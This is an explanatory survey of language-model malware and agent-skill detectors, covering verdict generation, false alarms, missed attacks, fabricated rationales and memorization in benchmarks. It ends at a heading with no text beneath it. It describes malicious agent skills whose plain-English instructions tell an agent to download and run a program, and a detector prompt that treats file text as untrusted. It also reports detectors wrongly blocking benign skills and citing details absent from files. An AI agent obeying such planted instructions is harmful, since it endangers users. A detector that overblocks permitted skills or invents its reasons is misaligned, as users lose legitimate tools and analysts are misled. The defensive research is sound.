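# Hallucinated, inconsistent and uncalibrated verdicts from language-model security detectors

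## How a language model judges a file, an email or an alert

A language-model security detector is software that uses a large language model to judge, from a text description, whether an item is malicious. The item, or artifact, can be a program file, an email, a web page, a software package, an add-on for an AI agent, or an alert from another security product. The model's reply normally contains a label (the verdict) and a written explanation (the rationale), and often a degree of confidence.

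Researchers were already training malware classifiers on Windows programs in 2001, long before language-model detectors appeared. Unlike those classifiers, language models accept nearly anything that can be represented as text, work without labelled samples from the organisation that uses them, and produce explanations in prose. These explanations are a large part of the appeal, but they also introduce a new kind of error, because a fluent explanation can be wrong about the file it describes.

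### From an unknown program to a decision

When a language model judges a Windows program that nobody in a company has seen before, ordinary analysis tools examine the file first, and the model receives their findings, called the evidence bundle, instead of the raw bytes. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) documents one such pipeline for Windows and Linux programs in full. A parser extracts the file's headers, the functions it imports from the operating system, its readable strings and its digital signature. Further checks flag possible web addresses, commands and signs of packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program so that its real contents appear only when it runs. An optional stage uses Ghidra, a decompiler, to turn the machine code into something close to C source. Another runs the program for 60 seconds in a virtual machine and logs the processes it starts, the files it touches and its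 simulated network traffic.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) adds capa, a tool that matches rules against the decompiled program. It lists the program's capabilities, such as injecting code into another process, and the corresponding entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviours.

A language model can only judge what the tools record. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) used sandbox reports, which are logs of a suspect file running on an isolated machine. It found that most of the malware its behaviour rules missed had left sparse reports, because the malware had either detected the sandbox and hidden its behaviour or crashed. Too much text can also prevent a verdict. In Choi's test, none of the six models returned a verdict on eleven malicious files, because the collector let single strings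 run to millions of characters, which made some bundles as large as 25 MB.

The next step is to prompt the model. Saul and colleagues used a simple prompt that tells the model it is an expert security analyst, includes the report, and asks for True (malicious) or False (benign) with a detailed explanation. Choi's prompt has more safeguards. It allows four labels (benign, suspicious, malicious, unknown), warns against treating an isolated string or imported function as proof, and marks text from inside the file as untrusted data whose instructions the model should ignore. The reply must follow a fixed format with fields for the label, a confidence and a short justification.

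In a neighbouring field, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) page for one agent add-on shows a verdict of "suspicious" with "medium" confidence, along with the model's name (gpt-5-mini) and a summary. According to the summary, the code mostly matched its stated purpose, but the documentation did not match the code, and an automatic quarantine function could be dangerous if an agent used it unsupervised.

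Software or a person then acts on the reply. A company might let software quarantine anything labeled "malicious" and send anything labeled "suspicious" or "unknown" to an analyst. Some services give no verdict. One from VirusTotal (2025) takes disassembled or decompiled code and returns a description, which analysts can keep as notes in their reverse-engineering tool while they decide for themselves.

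### Where such detectors run

VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, applies a language-model feature called Code Insight to uploaded files. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced in June that the security company Knostic had become another AI contributor. Knostic's system labels extensions for the Visual Studio Code editor benign, suspicious or malicious and gives each a risk level. Microsoft's *Agentic AI Phish Submission Analysis & Response* (2025), a roadmap entry now marked as launched, describes verdicts with written explanations for emails that customers report as phishing. In *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability*, soumyamishra (2025) announced on Microsoft's blog that the company's mail product also uses a language model to explain to administrators why it classed a submitted message as spam, phishing, bulk or clean.

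In web filtering, the model may supply only part of the evidence. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) describe an example in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*. A small model on the user's device extracts signals such as the apparent intent of a page, and Google's Safe Browsing service combines them with other information and gives the final verdict.

Alert triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to investigate, gives the model more authority. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent closes the alerts it classes as false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. It is generally available for emails that users report, and in preview for a set of cloud and identity alerts. Registries give models similar authority over uploads. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that VirusTotal would scan uploads to ClawHub, the marketplace for "skills", which are add-ons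 for the AI agent OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's announcement, a benign Code Insight verdict approved a skill automatically, a suspicious one added a warning and a malicious one blocked the download. OpenClaw also said that the scan was "not a silver bullet". ClawHub runs its own language-model judge as well, called ClawScan.

### How the model writes its answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt, the evidence bundle and whatever it has written so far. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

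The temperature setting controls how the program picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens with the probabilities that the model computed. At any other positive temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the model gives the label "malicious" 60% and "suspicious" 40%, the reply at temperature 1 is "malicious" six times in ten. At 0.1, the probabilities become about 98% and 2%, and at 0 the program always takes the more probable word. A low temperature can still leave the label inconsistent when the probabilities are nearly tied, since 51% and 49% become only about 60% and 40% at temperature 0.1.

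Choi ran the verdict question at a temperature of 0.1 and warns that a low temperature does not guarantee identical outputs. The effect of sampling depends heavily on the model. When Basciano and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, decisions changed in 1.88% of cases for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and in 15.16% for Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised for security.

The model generates its confidence score and rationale as text, just as it generates the label. It writes "0.9" because those characters were probable at that point in the text, and it makes no separate measurement of its confidence. If the format puts the label first, the model writes its justification after the label. Asking for the reasons first lets them influence the label, but as Choi notes, a plausible rationale still does not prove that the model reached its decision that way.

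### The older kind of detector, and its dial

A conventional classifier would treat the same Windows program differently. Saul and colleagues used one as a baseline, a set of decision trees whose outputs combine into one score. It takes in measurements such as file size, imported functions, the randomness of each section and a histogram of byte values, and it returns a number between 0 (certainly benign) and 1 (certainly malware). The researchers trained it to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on the benign files in a validation set, which gave a decision threshold of 0.983. One piece of malware, from a family that first appeared four months after the training data, scored 0.36 and so passed as benign. An operator worried about such misses could lower the threshold, and could first use labelled files to count how many extra false alarms the change would cause.

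A generated label has no adjustable threshold. An operator can ask for stricter judgement in the prompt, but has to rerun the whole test to learn how much stricter the model has become. A language model can also raise far more false alarms. Over the test months, the tree classifier flagged about 0.1% of benign files. Saul and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro directly about 500 malicious and 500 benign sandbox reports from the same collection, and it caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. The classifier, however, missed more malware as it aged. Its miss rate on malware families from its own training data stayed below 5% for nine months and reached about 15% in the last two months of the test year.

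One way to get a proper score from a language model is to ask it a yes-or-no question and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This requires access to the token probabilities. Basciano and colleagues did this with two ordinary language models, but most of their study concerns System One decision models, a class that appeared in September 2026. These models read a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer without generating any text.

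These models' malware scores came from several methods. One was the direct verdict question of whether the program is malware. Another used 32 behaviour questions on narrow matters, such as whether the program injects code into other processes, and combined the answers with a small set of decision trees. A third, the trained readout, fitted a small classifier to the model's internal representation of the evidence instead of using its answers.

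### Counting the errors

The standard measures all come from four counts. The counts below are from Choi's test, in which two models read the same evidence bundles for 300 malicious and 297 benign Windows files. "Flagged" means a verdict of suspicious or malicious, and a failed request counts as not flagged.

| Model | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, not flagged | Benign, flagged | Benign, not flagged |
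|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 298 | 2 | 55 | 242 |
| GLM-5.2 | 275 | 25 | 3 | 294 |

Recall is the share of malicious artifacts that the detector flags. Gemini flagged 298 of 300, or 99.3%, and GLM flagged 91.7%. The false positive rate is the share of benign artifacts that the detector flags, which was 18.5% for Gemini and 1.0% for GLM. Precision is the share of flagged artifacts that are malicious. It was 298 of 353, or 84.4%, for Gemini and 98.9% for GLM. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum. It was 91.3% for Gemini and 95.2% for GLM.

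GLM therefore has the higher F1, although it missed 25 malicious files and Gemini missed two. Whether it should rank higher depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which F1 does not take into account. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all incoming artifacts that are malicious. The base rate was about one half in this test and is usually far lower in live traffic, which lowers precision even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

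Detectors that return a score can also be measured by AUROC, the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. CLM-8B, one of the decision models that Basciano and colleagues tested, had an AUROC of 0.7194 with the direct verdict question, 0.9763 with the behaviour questions and 0.9943 with the trained readout.

The last two AUROC scores are close, but the methods differ greatly in practice. With thresholds set to allow about 1% false positives, the behaviour questions caught 57.90% of the malware and the trained readout caught 90.90%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no security team would tolerate.

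### Four faults that need separate names

People often call every failure of these systems "hallucination", so the word covers at least four different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A language model can reach a wrong verdict from a true observation. Saul and colleagues describe a program with a valid signature, a registered copyright and no detections on VirusTotal. Gemini classified it as malware, partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The program did change them, so checking that claim against the sandbox report would have confirmed it. But Gemini gave this change too much weight as evidence of malware. When the researchers turned the behaviour into a detection rule and ran it on 7,006 benign programs, 158 matched.

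Verdicts can also vary between runs without affecting accuracy. Choi had GLM-5.2 classify the same 29 Linux programs ten times each. Whether a program triggered an alert never changed across the ten runs, but five programs received different labels. A test that counts only alerts would give all ten runs the same score, but a registry that blocks "malicious" uploads and only warns about "suspicious" ones could treat the same upload differently from one run to the next.

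A fabricated reason is a statement that the artifact contains something it does not contain, and it can accompany a correct verdict. For example, a report may rightly call a password stealer malicious but cite a domain that appears nowhere in the file, and blocking that domain would not help the analyst. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026) criticizes convincing AI-written reports that earn praise online despite being full of mistakes and assumptions. Basciano and colleagues asked CLM-8B about randomly chosen imported functions that were absent from its evidence text, and it answered that they were present 17.15% of the time. The same model's trained readout caught 90.90% of the malware. These figures come from two different outputs across many files, so they do not show how often a correct verdict on a single file comes with an invented reason, but they do show that good detection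 does not require accurate reporting of what the file contains.

Finally, the confidence can mislead even when a detector has no other fault, as when it is right on 95 files in every 100 but states 60% for each of them. Repeatable answers can still be miscalibrated. When Basciano and colleagues restarted the server and asked CLM-8B the direct verdict question again, it gave exactly the same probability for each of 1,831 files, although 0.55% of verdicts flipped in a separate test that repeated an unchanged request. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the frequency of being right, was still 0.3691, or about 37 percentage points. A correction fitted on separate files cut the gap to 0.0479. However, the underlying scores for malicious and benign files overlapped too much for the corrected probabilities to support a rule that decides the clear cases and defers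 the rest at a 1% error rate.

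## Which benign and malicious artifacts are misjudged, and why

Four studies from 2026 measured wrong verdicts in enough detail to show where many of them come from. Three tested Windows or Linux programs, and one tested add-ons for AI agents. The studies used different files, models and evidence, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Designs and headline results

In the smallest test, Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 1,000 sandbox reports. The model flagged 96.2% of the malware but also 8.8% of the benign programs. Of the 19 malicious programs it did not flag, it called 16 benign. The other three got no verdict because Google's service rejected their reports as prohibited content.

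Choi tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, using only evidence that tools can collect without running the file. Each model judged every program in two ways. In one, it returned only a label. In the other, it listed claims about the program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula turned the list into a label. The formula gives each category a weight, such as 2.2 for suspicious use of system functions, 1.0 for a network address and −1.5 for a sign of legitimacy. It multiplies each claim's weight by a factor that rises with severity from 0.55 to 1.5, then adds up the products. Choi set the weights by hand and chose each model's cut-off using 197 separate files.

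Direct labels were more accurate for all six models. The error rates in the table are for direct labels, and a failed request counts as an error.

| Model | Benign flagged, Windows | Malware not flagged, Windows | Benign flagged, Linux | Malware not flagged, Linux | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, scored claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 93.1% | 72.0% |
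| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 26.8% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 95.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.7% | 23.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.4% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 40.6% | 85.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 96.2% | 88.0% |

Qwen3.5-397B failed to flag 31 malicious Linux programs, but 28 of those misses were due to a failed request rather than a misjudgement. Its direct label was correct for 99.7% of the 1,154 programs on which both methods produced usable output.

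The accuracies also make the models look better than they are, because the two classes are easy to tell apart by superficial features. In this collection, 88.3% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, compared with 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. Choi trained a small classifier that used only a program's processor type, size, byte randomness, and whether it was packed or signed. Its balanced accuracy on the Windows programs (the average of its success rates on benign and malicious files) was 93.6%, slightly above the six models' direct average of 92.4%. The classifier had the advantage of training on files from the same collection, but a high score on these files is still weak evidence that a model understood what the programs do.

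*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign agent skills from seven datasets. A skill is a folder of written instructions for an AI agent, sometimes with scripts. ClawHub's own moderation engine and a community tool called skillscan-security only match rules. Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's skillspector can add a language model to their rules. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and the community-made skill-vetter rely on a model throughout. The study ran the four detectors that can use a model with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4.

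The best combination was skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which blocked 93.0% of the malicious skills and 6.3% of the benign ones. ClawHub's rule engine never blocked a benign skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Adding a model generally helped. For example, skill-scanner's recall rose from 36.1% with rules alone to 95.1% with Qwen3.6, though its false positive rate also rose, from 12.0% to 17.8%.

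Basciano and colleagues compared 13 models on 10,829 Windows programs, of which 4,703 were malicious. Eleven were decision models, and the other two were the ordinary language models Qwen3-8B and Foundation-Sec-8B. All 13 have at most about 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained on malware first seen up to October 2019, set thresholds on the next two months, and tested on malware from January to September 2020. The models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.86 when asked directly whether a program was malware. Classifiers trained on the internal representations of ten of the models reached about 0.99.

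### Benign artifacts that resemble attacks

Many false alarms concern harmless software that does something malware also does. The signed program that Gemini 3 Pro flagged partly for changing proxy settings is a clear case, since 2.3% of the benign programs that Saul and colleagues checked did the same. At that rate, if one file in a hundred were malicious and every malicious file changed the proxy settings, about seven in ten of the files that changed them would still be benign.

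Gemini classified each report in isolation, without any such figure. Saul and colleagues therefore had it write detection rules instead, 13,998 of them from 4,307 malware reports, each for a behaviour it identified as a sign of malware. They discarded rules that were faulty or slow, or that matched any of 7,006 benign programs, which left 8,648. Alone, these rules caught 94.2% of the malware in the test months and flagged 1.6% of the benign programs. A vote combining the rules, a conventional classifier and Gemini's own verdict lowered the false positive rate to 0.03% and caught 96.4% of the malware. Gemini seems to be good at picking out behaviours that malware shows, but much worse at estimating how often ordinary software shows them too.

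Detectors make similar errors on agent skills. Yang and colleagues read up to three findings behind each wrongly blocked skill, 2,790 in all, from both rule-based and model-based modes. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials, configuration files or other local data. Nearly half of that group described ordinary communication with a service. For example, a detector blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent its API key to ClawCall, the service that had issued the key. Programs normally log in this way. The detectors flagged such operations without adequately checking whose data was involved, where it was going or whether the skill needed it for its stated job.

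Another 19% of the findings concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as commands passed to the operating system. In just over half of these cases, the input came only from the user, local files or the program itself. Almost all the rest were misreadings, such as treating a sample command in the documentation as real code. Only 1% involved input that an attacker could control, which would show a vulnerability rather than a malicious author.

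Forceful wording also caused false positives. One skill included an instruction for the agent not to ask the user's permission before starting the third phase of a task, and a detector wrongly flagged this as an attempt to bypass permission checks.

Each detector had its own typical false alarm, which often matched what it was designed to look for. Skillspector makes a separate model call to compare a skill's description with its behaviour, and when it used a model, such mismatches made up 40% of the findings behind its false alarms. AI-Infra-Guard's audit stage looks for exploitable vulnerabilities as well as malice, and exploitable code made up 52% of the findings behind its false alarms. Skill-vetter also raised concerns when a skill's code was missing or unreadable, which justifies uncertainty but does not show malice. Skillspector with GPT-5.4 flagged the trading skill vibetrader because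 it lacked risk warnings and confirmation steps for live trades.

People also find some of these skills hard to judge. When the researchers reviewed 157 skills that an earlier dataset had labelled malicious, they confirmed 95, reclassified 34 as benign, and excluded the other 28 as merely risky or ambiguous.

The volume of warnings on a live marketplace suggests that false alarms are common there. Yang and colleagues collected 84,560 skillspector reports from ClawHub and found that the detector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. By comparison, an earlier survey they cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Nobody has checked the skillspector verdicts one by one, so they do not give a false positive rate.

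### Malicious artifacts that detectors identify and still pass

Most of the attacks that the rule-based modes missed were ones they never identified at all. For instance, one skill tells the reader in plain English to download a program called "openclaw-agent" and run it before analysing Bitcoin data. Rules fail on this skill because it contains no command for them to match.

In the modes that use a language model, most misses happened later. Yang and colleagues compared the detectors' reports and logs with the malicious content of each missed skill. The table pools the results for all three models, so one skill can count up to three times. It leaves out skills the researchers decided were not malicious after all.

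| Detector with a model | Misses | Found but rated too low | Found but dismissed or filtered out | Never identified | Share found but not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 185 | 119 | 0 | 66 | 64.3% |
| skillspector | 446 | 203 | 109 | 134 | 70.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 28 | 324 | 47 | 88.2% |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 0 | 151 | 16 | 90.4% |

The skillspector figure is less certain than the others. Its 109 filtered cases are skills the detector would have blocked on rules alone, and some of those rules may have matched something other than the attack.

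Skill-vetter and AI-Infra-Guard often recorded why they dismissed a finding. Skill-vetter's most common reason, in 92 of 151 cases, was that the skill contained no executable code. AI-Infra-Guard gave the same kind of reason in 90 of 324 cases. But a skill can do harm without code, because an agent may carry out whatever the text tells it to do. The reasoning fits ordinary malware, where a text file does nothing until a program runs it. A model that applies it to skills can pass a plain-English attack, even though it can read the attack and no rule would match it.

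AI-Infra-Guard dismissed 120 findings as outside its scope, including instructions to bias company valuations, which it classed as a compliance problem. Both AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter also passed attacks whose harm would come later. Skill-vetter reported that a script changing the source of future software installations could bring in tampered packages, but it passed the skill because the change itself did no direct harm. In 19 cases, skill-vetter recommended removing the dangerous part before installation but did not block the skill. In 29 other cases, AI-Infra-Guard dropped a finding between its early stages and its final report without giving a reason.

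These are the models' stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdicts. They still suggest a remedy, which Yang and colleagues tested by adding two blocks of instructions to skill-vetter. The first instructed the model not to dismiss an identified attack because it lacked executable code, its harm was delayed, or someone could remove it later. The second listed benign uses of sensitive operations. On a benchmark not used in the failure analysis, GPT-5.4's misses fell from an average of 52.3 to 32.3 out of 154 malicious skills, while Qwen3.6's rose slightly, from 109.3 to 114.3. Even before the change, Qwen3.6 with skill-vetter missed about 71% of malicious skills on this benchmark, compared with 7.0% in the main test.

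Raising the severity of all such findings would not solve the problem. One skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills but also 29.3% of benign ones.

Other attacks never reach the model. In 39 of the 66 cases where skill-scanner failed to identify the malicious content, the skill's instructions exceeded a size limit and the detector left them out of the prompt. The malware that crashed or hid its behaviour in Saul and colleagues' sandboxes also left little evidence to judge. Choi measured the effect of missing evidence by deleting certain indicator fields from the evidence for 182 programs. Across three models, recall fell by 10.0 percentage points for direct labels and by 29.2 points for scored claims.

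### What a direct verdict question leaves out

Even when the evidence reaches the model, asking a single question about malice can leave much of it unused. Basciano and colleagues showed this by reading decisions from the same models in different ways. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the 13 models. A dash means they did not train a readout for that model.

| Model | Direct verdict question | 32 behaviour questions | Trained readout |
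|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 0.859 | 0.973 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.739 | 0.949 | – |
| CLM-8B | 0.719 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.693 | 0.983 | 0.995 |
| decider-4b | 0.667 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| Laya multilingual 322M | 0.652 | 0.913 | 0.985 |
| Liquid d1-omni-600M | 0.403 | 0.944 | – |

Liquid d1-omni-600M scored 0.403, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rank benign programs as more suspicious than malware. However, its answers to the behaviour questions separated the same benign and malicious files well.

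Suppose the evidence lists an entry that starts the program at login, functions for writing into another process, and a packed section. A behaviour question covers one of these and defines what counts as a yes, so the model mostly has to find the relevant lines. To answer the direct question, the model has to weigh all the evidence at once. The right weights depend on how often each feature appears in malware and in ordinary installers, and Basciano and colleagues argue that these general-purpose models never learned that. With the behaviour questions, decision trees learn the weights from labelled files.

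Combining the answers with an untrained formula that treats each behaviour as independent evidence gave worse results than a fitted combination for all 13 models. The lack of fitting probably also helps explain why scored claims did badly in Choi's test, where the weights were set by hand. Even with a cut-off chosen using the test labels, scored claims did worse than direct labels in that test. Breaking a verdict into parts seems to help mainly when the method for combining them is fitted to labelled files.

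A trained readout can be as simple as a linear classifier, which reached 0.9955 on CLM-8B's internal representation. That representation therefore contained the information needed to separate the classes, although the model's answer to the direct question did not convey it.

Two facts count against crediting the language models with the whole improvement. First, the direct question ranked files without using any labelled examples, while the other two methods learned from labelled malware and benign programs. Second, a plain statistical classifier that used the facts in the evidence text, with no language model, reached 0.9901, which is higher than any of the 13 models scored with the behaviour questions and only slightly below CLM-8B's trained readout.

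Trained readouts can also fail on files from a new source. CLM-8B's readout caught 90.90% of the malware in the main test. With the same threshold, it caught 51.87% in a separate collection from 2017, while the classifier without a language model caught 66.46%. The readout still ranked most of the 2017 malware above the benign files (AUROC 0.9472), so the main problem was that the threshold did not suit the 2017 collection.

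None of the four studies compared all three methods on a large model. In Choi's test, the larger models' direct labels were far better than the direct scores here, though the files were different and perhaps easier. The loss from asking only one question is probably smaller for large models.

### Project Ire on easy and hard files

Project Ire's results depended heavily on the choice of test files. This Microsoft agent reverse-engineers a program, assembles a chain of evidence and gives a verdict of malicious or benign. Microsoft Research's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports that, on publicly available Windows drivers, the agent classified 90% of all files correctly and flagged 2% of the benign ones, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. The published figures are for the whole agent, not for a particular language model.

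A harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had been unable to classify and that experts had not yet reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*. ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer* reports that none of the files had been in the agent's training data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a precision of 0.89, a false positive rate of 4% and a recall of only 0.26, meaning the agent missed about three quarters of the malware. Microsoft called the overall performance "moderate" but saw potential for deployment because there were few false alarms.

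Nearly nine in ten of the files the agent flagged were malicious. Some press coverage confused this figure, the agent's precision, with its recall. The Hacker News (2025), for example, reported that the agent had correctly classified nearly nine in ten of the malicious files. Precision also depends on the share of tested files that are malicious. The published precision, recall and false positive rate imply that this share was slightly more than half. If only one file in a hundred were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6%.

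Microsoft planned to use the prototype in its Defender security products under the name Binary Analyzer. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page cites the precision and recall from the driver test as measures of the agent's accuracy.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

The four studies do not show errors falling steadily from one model generation to the next. None tested the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so those models' error rates on files like these remain unmeasured.

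The decision models released in September and October 2026 are the newest in the comparison, but they all scored lower on the direct question than the older Qwen3-8B. The best of them, CLM-8B, scored 0.719, compared with 0.739 for Qwen3-8B. The decision models are built for speed, and most are much smaller than Qwen3-8B, so this is not a fair test of progress in frontier models.

Choi's results include one pair of models from successive generations of the same family, Gemma. The older Gemma3-27B raised so many false alarms with direct labels that scored claims did better than direct labels by 16.3 percentage points, whereas direct labels did better for the six main models. Gemma4-31B flagged only 1.7% of the benign Windows programs but missed 23.3% of the Windows malware, the most of any model in the main test.

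In Yang and colleagues' study, changing the model mostly traded missed malicious skills for wrongly blocked benign ones. With skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills than Qwen3.6 (94.6% compared with 93.0%), but it blocked 30.8% of benign skills, while Qwen3.6 blocked 6.3%. The instructions mattered about as much as the model. In a fresh sample of 150 benign skills, GPT-5.4 wrongly blocked an average of 66.3 under skill-vetter's original instructions, and Qwen3.6 blocked 12.7. The added instructions reduced GPT-5.4's average to 8.7.

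## Whether memorized public samples inflate measured accuracy

The malware in all three program tests came from public collections. Saul et al. and Basciano et al. used BODMAS, a set of 57,293 malicious Windows programs first seen in 2019 and 2020. Choi used MalwareBazaar, a site where researchers share samples. Security companies publish reports on such malware, and those reports may be in language models' training data. If so, a model could do well on a test because it was trained on descriptions of the files, and do worse on a file that nobody has described yet.

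### How recognition can replace analysis

A published report on a password stealer might list its hash (a fingerprint computed from the file), the domain it contacts and a misspelling in one of its error messages. If the evidence bundle contains any of these, a model that has read the report can answer "malicious" without weighing what the program does. The verdict is correct, but the model might miss a rebuilt version with a new hash, domain and message. Recognition can also help with benign files. Choi warns that product names, publishers and filenames may let a model recognise familiar software without being able to judge unfamiliar software.

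Evidence bundles contain enough information to identify known malware. Choi removed family names from the bundles and trained a simple text classifier to name each program's malware family. It was correct for 61.1% of the Windows programs, which came from 16 families, and 83.1% of the Linux programs, which came from 10. Always guessing the most common family would have scored 10.5% and 15.4%. In a related test, deleting the fields that list web addresses and domains changed the results by less than two percentage points, because other strings still revealed the family. The classifier had labelled examples of every family, so its accuracy shows that recognition is possible, but not that language models rely on it.

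Researchers often don't rule out the possibility that memorized samples inflated their results. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 conference papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They judged that test data had leaked or probably leaked into training in 47 of them, and only ten of those 47 discussed the problem. They rated the leak "likely" in 27 of the 47, typically because the test data had been online before the model's training cutoff but nobody could prove that the model had trained on it.

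Some other problems can produce results that look like memorization. Near-copies of one program can be in both the training set and the test set. The malicious and benign files can differ in ways unrelated to malice, such as compilation year. Malware also changes over time, so newer files can be harder for any detector, whether or not it memorized older samples, as happened with the ageing tree classifier in Saul and colleagues' test.

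### Duplicates and shortcuts in malware collections

Basciano and colleagues kept only one file from each group of BODMAS files with identical executable sections, which removed 79.8% of the collection and left 11,562 files. Without this step, a detector trained on part of BODMAS could score well on the rest by matching copies. Basciano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such redundancy inflated a model's score at labelling malware behaviour by up to 35.6 percentage points.

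Near-copies within a collection matter less for a model that only receives a prompt, because it has not trained on another part of the same collection. Choi's 1,195 programs formed 1,001 clusters of near-copies. Choi did not train the six language models on any of these programs, so the main risk was overstating the number of independent cases in the test. To account for this, Choi resampled whole clusters when calculating confidence intervals.

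Irrelevant differences between the classes can be just as strong a clue. In a pilot by Basciano and colleagues, the year in a program's compilation timestamp alone separated malware from benign files with an AUROC of 0.83, and the name of the compiler toolchain did so with 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers therefore removed timestamps, hashes and filenames from the evidence, and replaced revealing details such as build paths with neutral labels.

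Restoring the original details raised the AUROC of CLM-8B's trained readout by only 0.0012. Restoring some fields that an attacker can control, and that the evidence normally omits, raised the AUROC of the direct verdict question more, by 0.097. A model can therefore use a shortcut even without training on the collection.

A language model's general knowledge may protect it from some shortcuts. Saul and colleagues cite a set of sandbox reports in which the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of samples, every one of them malware. A statistical classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, but they argue that a language model has already learned that Spotify is a music service.

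Shortcuts alone can produce high accuracy. Choi's metadata-only classifier saw just five surface features of each program and reached 91.2% accuracy across the Windows and Linux programs. On the 300 programs where this classifier was least certain, its accuracy was 71.0%, while the direct verdicts of the six language models were still 84.0% to 94.0% accurate. No language model dropped more than 5.8 points from its full-set score. The models were evidently using more than those five features, although this test cannot show whether they analysed the remaining evidence or recognised something in it.

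### What leaked answers can add

The clearest measurement of inflation comes from software vulnerability detection. Evertz and colleagues used Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, three public datasets of functions labelled vulnerable or not. For each dataset, they trained CodeT5+, a language model for code, on 60% of the functions, validated it on 20% and tested it on the rest. They then trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test functions to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share of test functions added. Adding 20% of them raised it by 0.08 to 0.11.

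This experiment shows that leakage can inflate a score, but it tested a strong form of leakage: the models trained for ten passes on data that included test functions with their correct labels. A general-purpose model's training data is more likely to include a malware sample in a blog post, perhaps once, and without the label in the form that the test requires. The measured gain is therefore a better guide to fine-tuned detectors whose training files overlap with the test files than to a general model that is only prompted.

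### Comparing old files with new ones

If memorizing public samples inflates a model's accuracy, the model should do worse on recent files. Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, used Ghidra to decompile Windows programs and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each was malware. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% on files from 2017 to 64.2% on files from 2025.

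| | 2017 files | 2025 files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 355 | 120 |
| Benign files | 364 | 28 |
| Share malicious | 49% | 81% |
| Malicious files caught | 74.4% | 59.2% |
| Benign files passed | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 64.2% |

About half of the 15.9-point drop comes from the change in the mix of benign and malicious files. Gemini was better at recognizing benign files than at detecting malware in both years, and the 2025 set contained far more malware. With the 2025 success rates and the 2017 mix, accuracy would have been 72.6%.

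Recall did fall, from 74.4% to 59.2%. The newer set has only 120 malicious files, so the true fall could plausibly be from about 5 to 25 percentage points. The unchanged result on benign files is even less certain because it is based on only 28 files, four of which were misclassified.

The files also differed in type. The 2017 malware samples were all backdoors, which give an attacker remote access, while the 2025 samples came from 49 families, most commonly the password stealer LummaStealer. The researchers deliberately chose difficult benign files for 2025, namely drivers and low-level utilities that work closely with the operating system, as malware often does.

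Two further results suggest that memorization was not the main cause. A conventional classifier, which was not trained on web text, fell further than Gemini, from 98.5% to about 74%. Its reported precision implies that it flagged 24 of the 28 benign files, so the new set was hard for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Chawla and Prasad also fine-tuned Gemini on 200 of the 2017 files. The tuned model caught 84.2% of the 2025 malware, a higher share than the original model caught in either year, and wrongly flagged six benign files instead of four. Tuning on 2017 files could not have taught it to recognise individual samples from 2025. The tuning may have made it better at recognising malicious code or simply more likely to answer "malicious", and 28 benign files are too few to tell which.

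### Tests that found little sign of memorization

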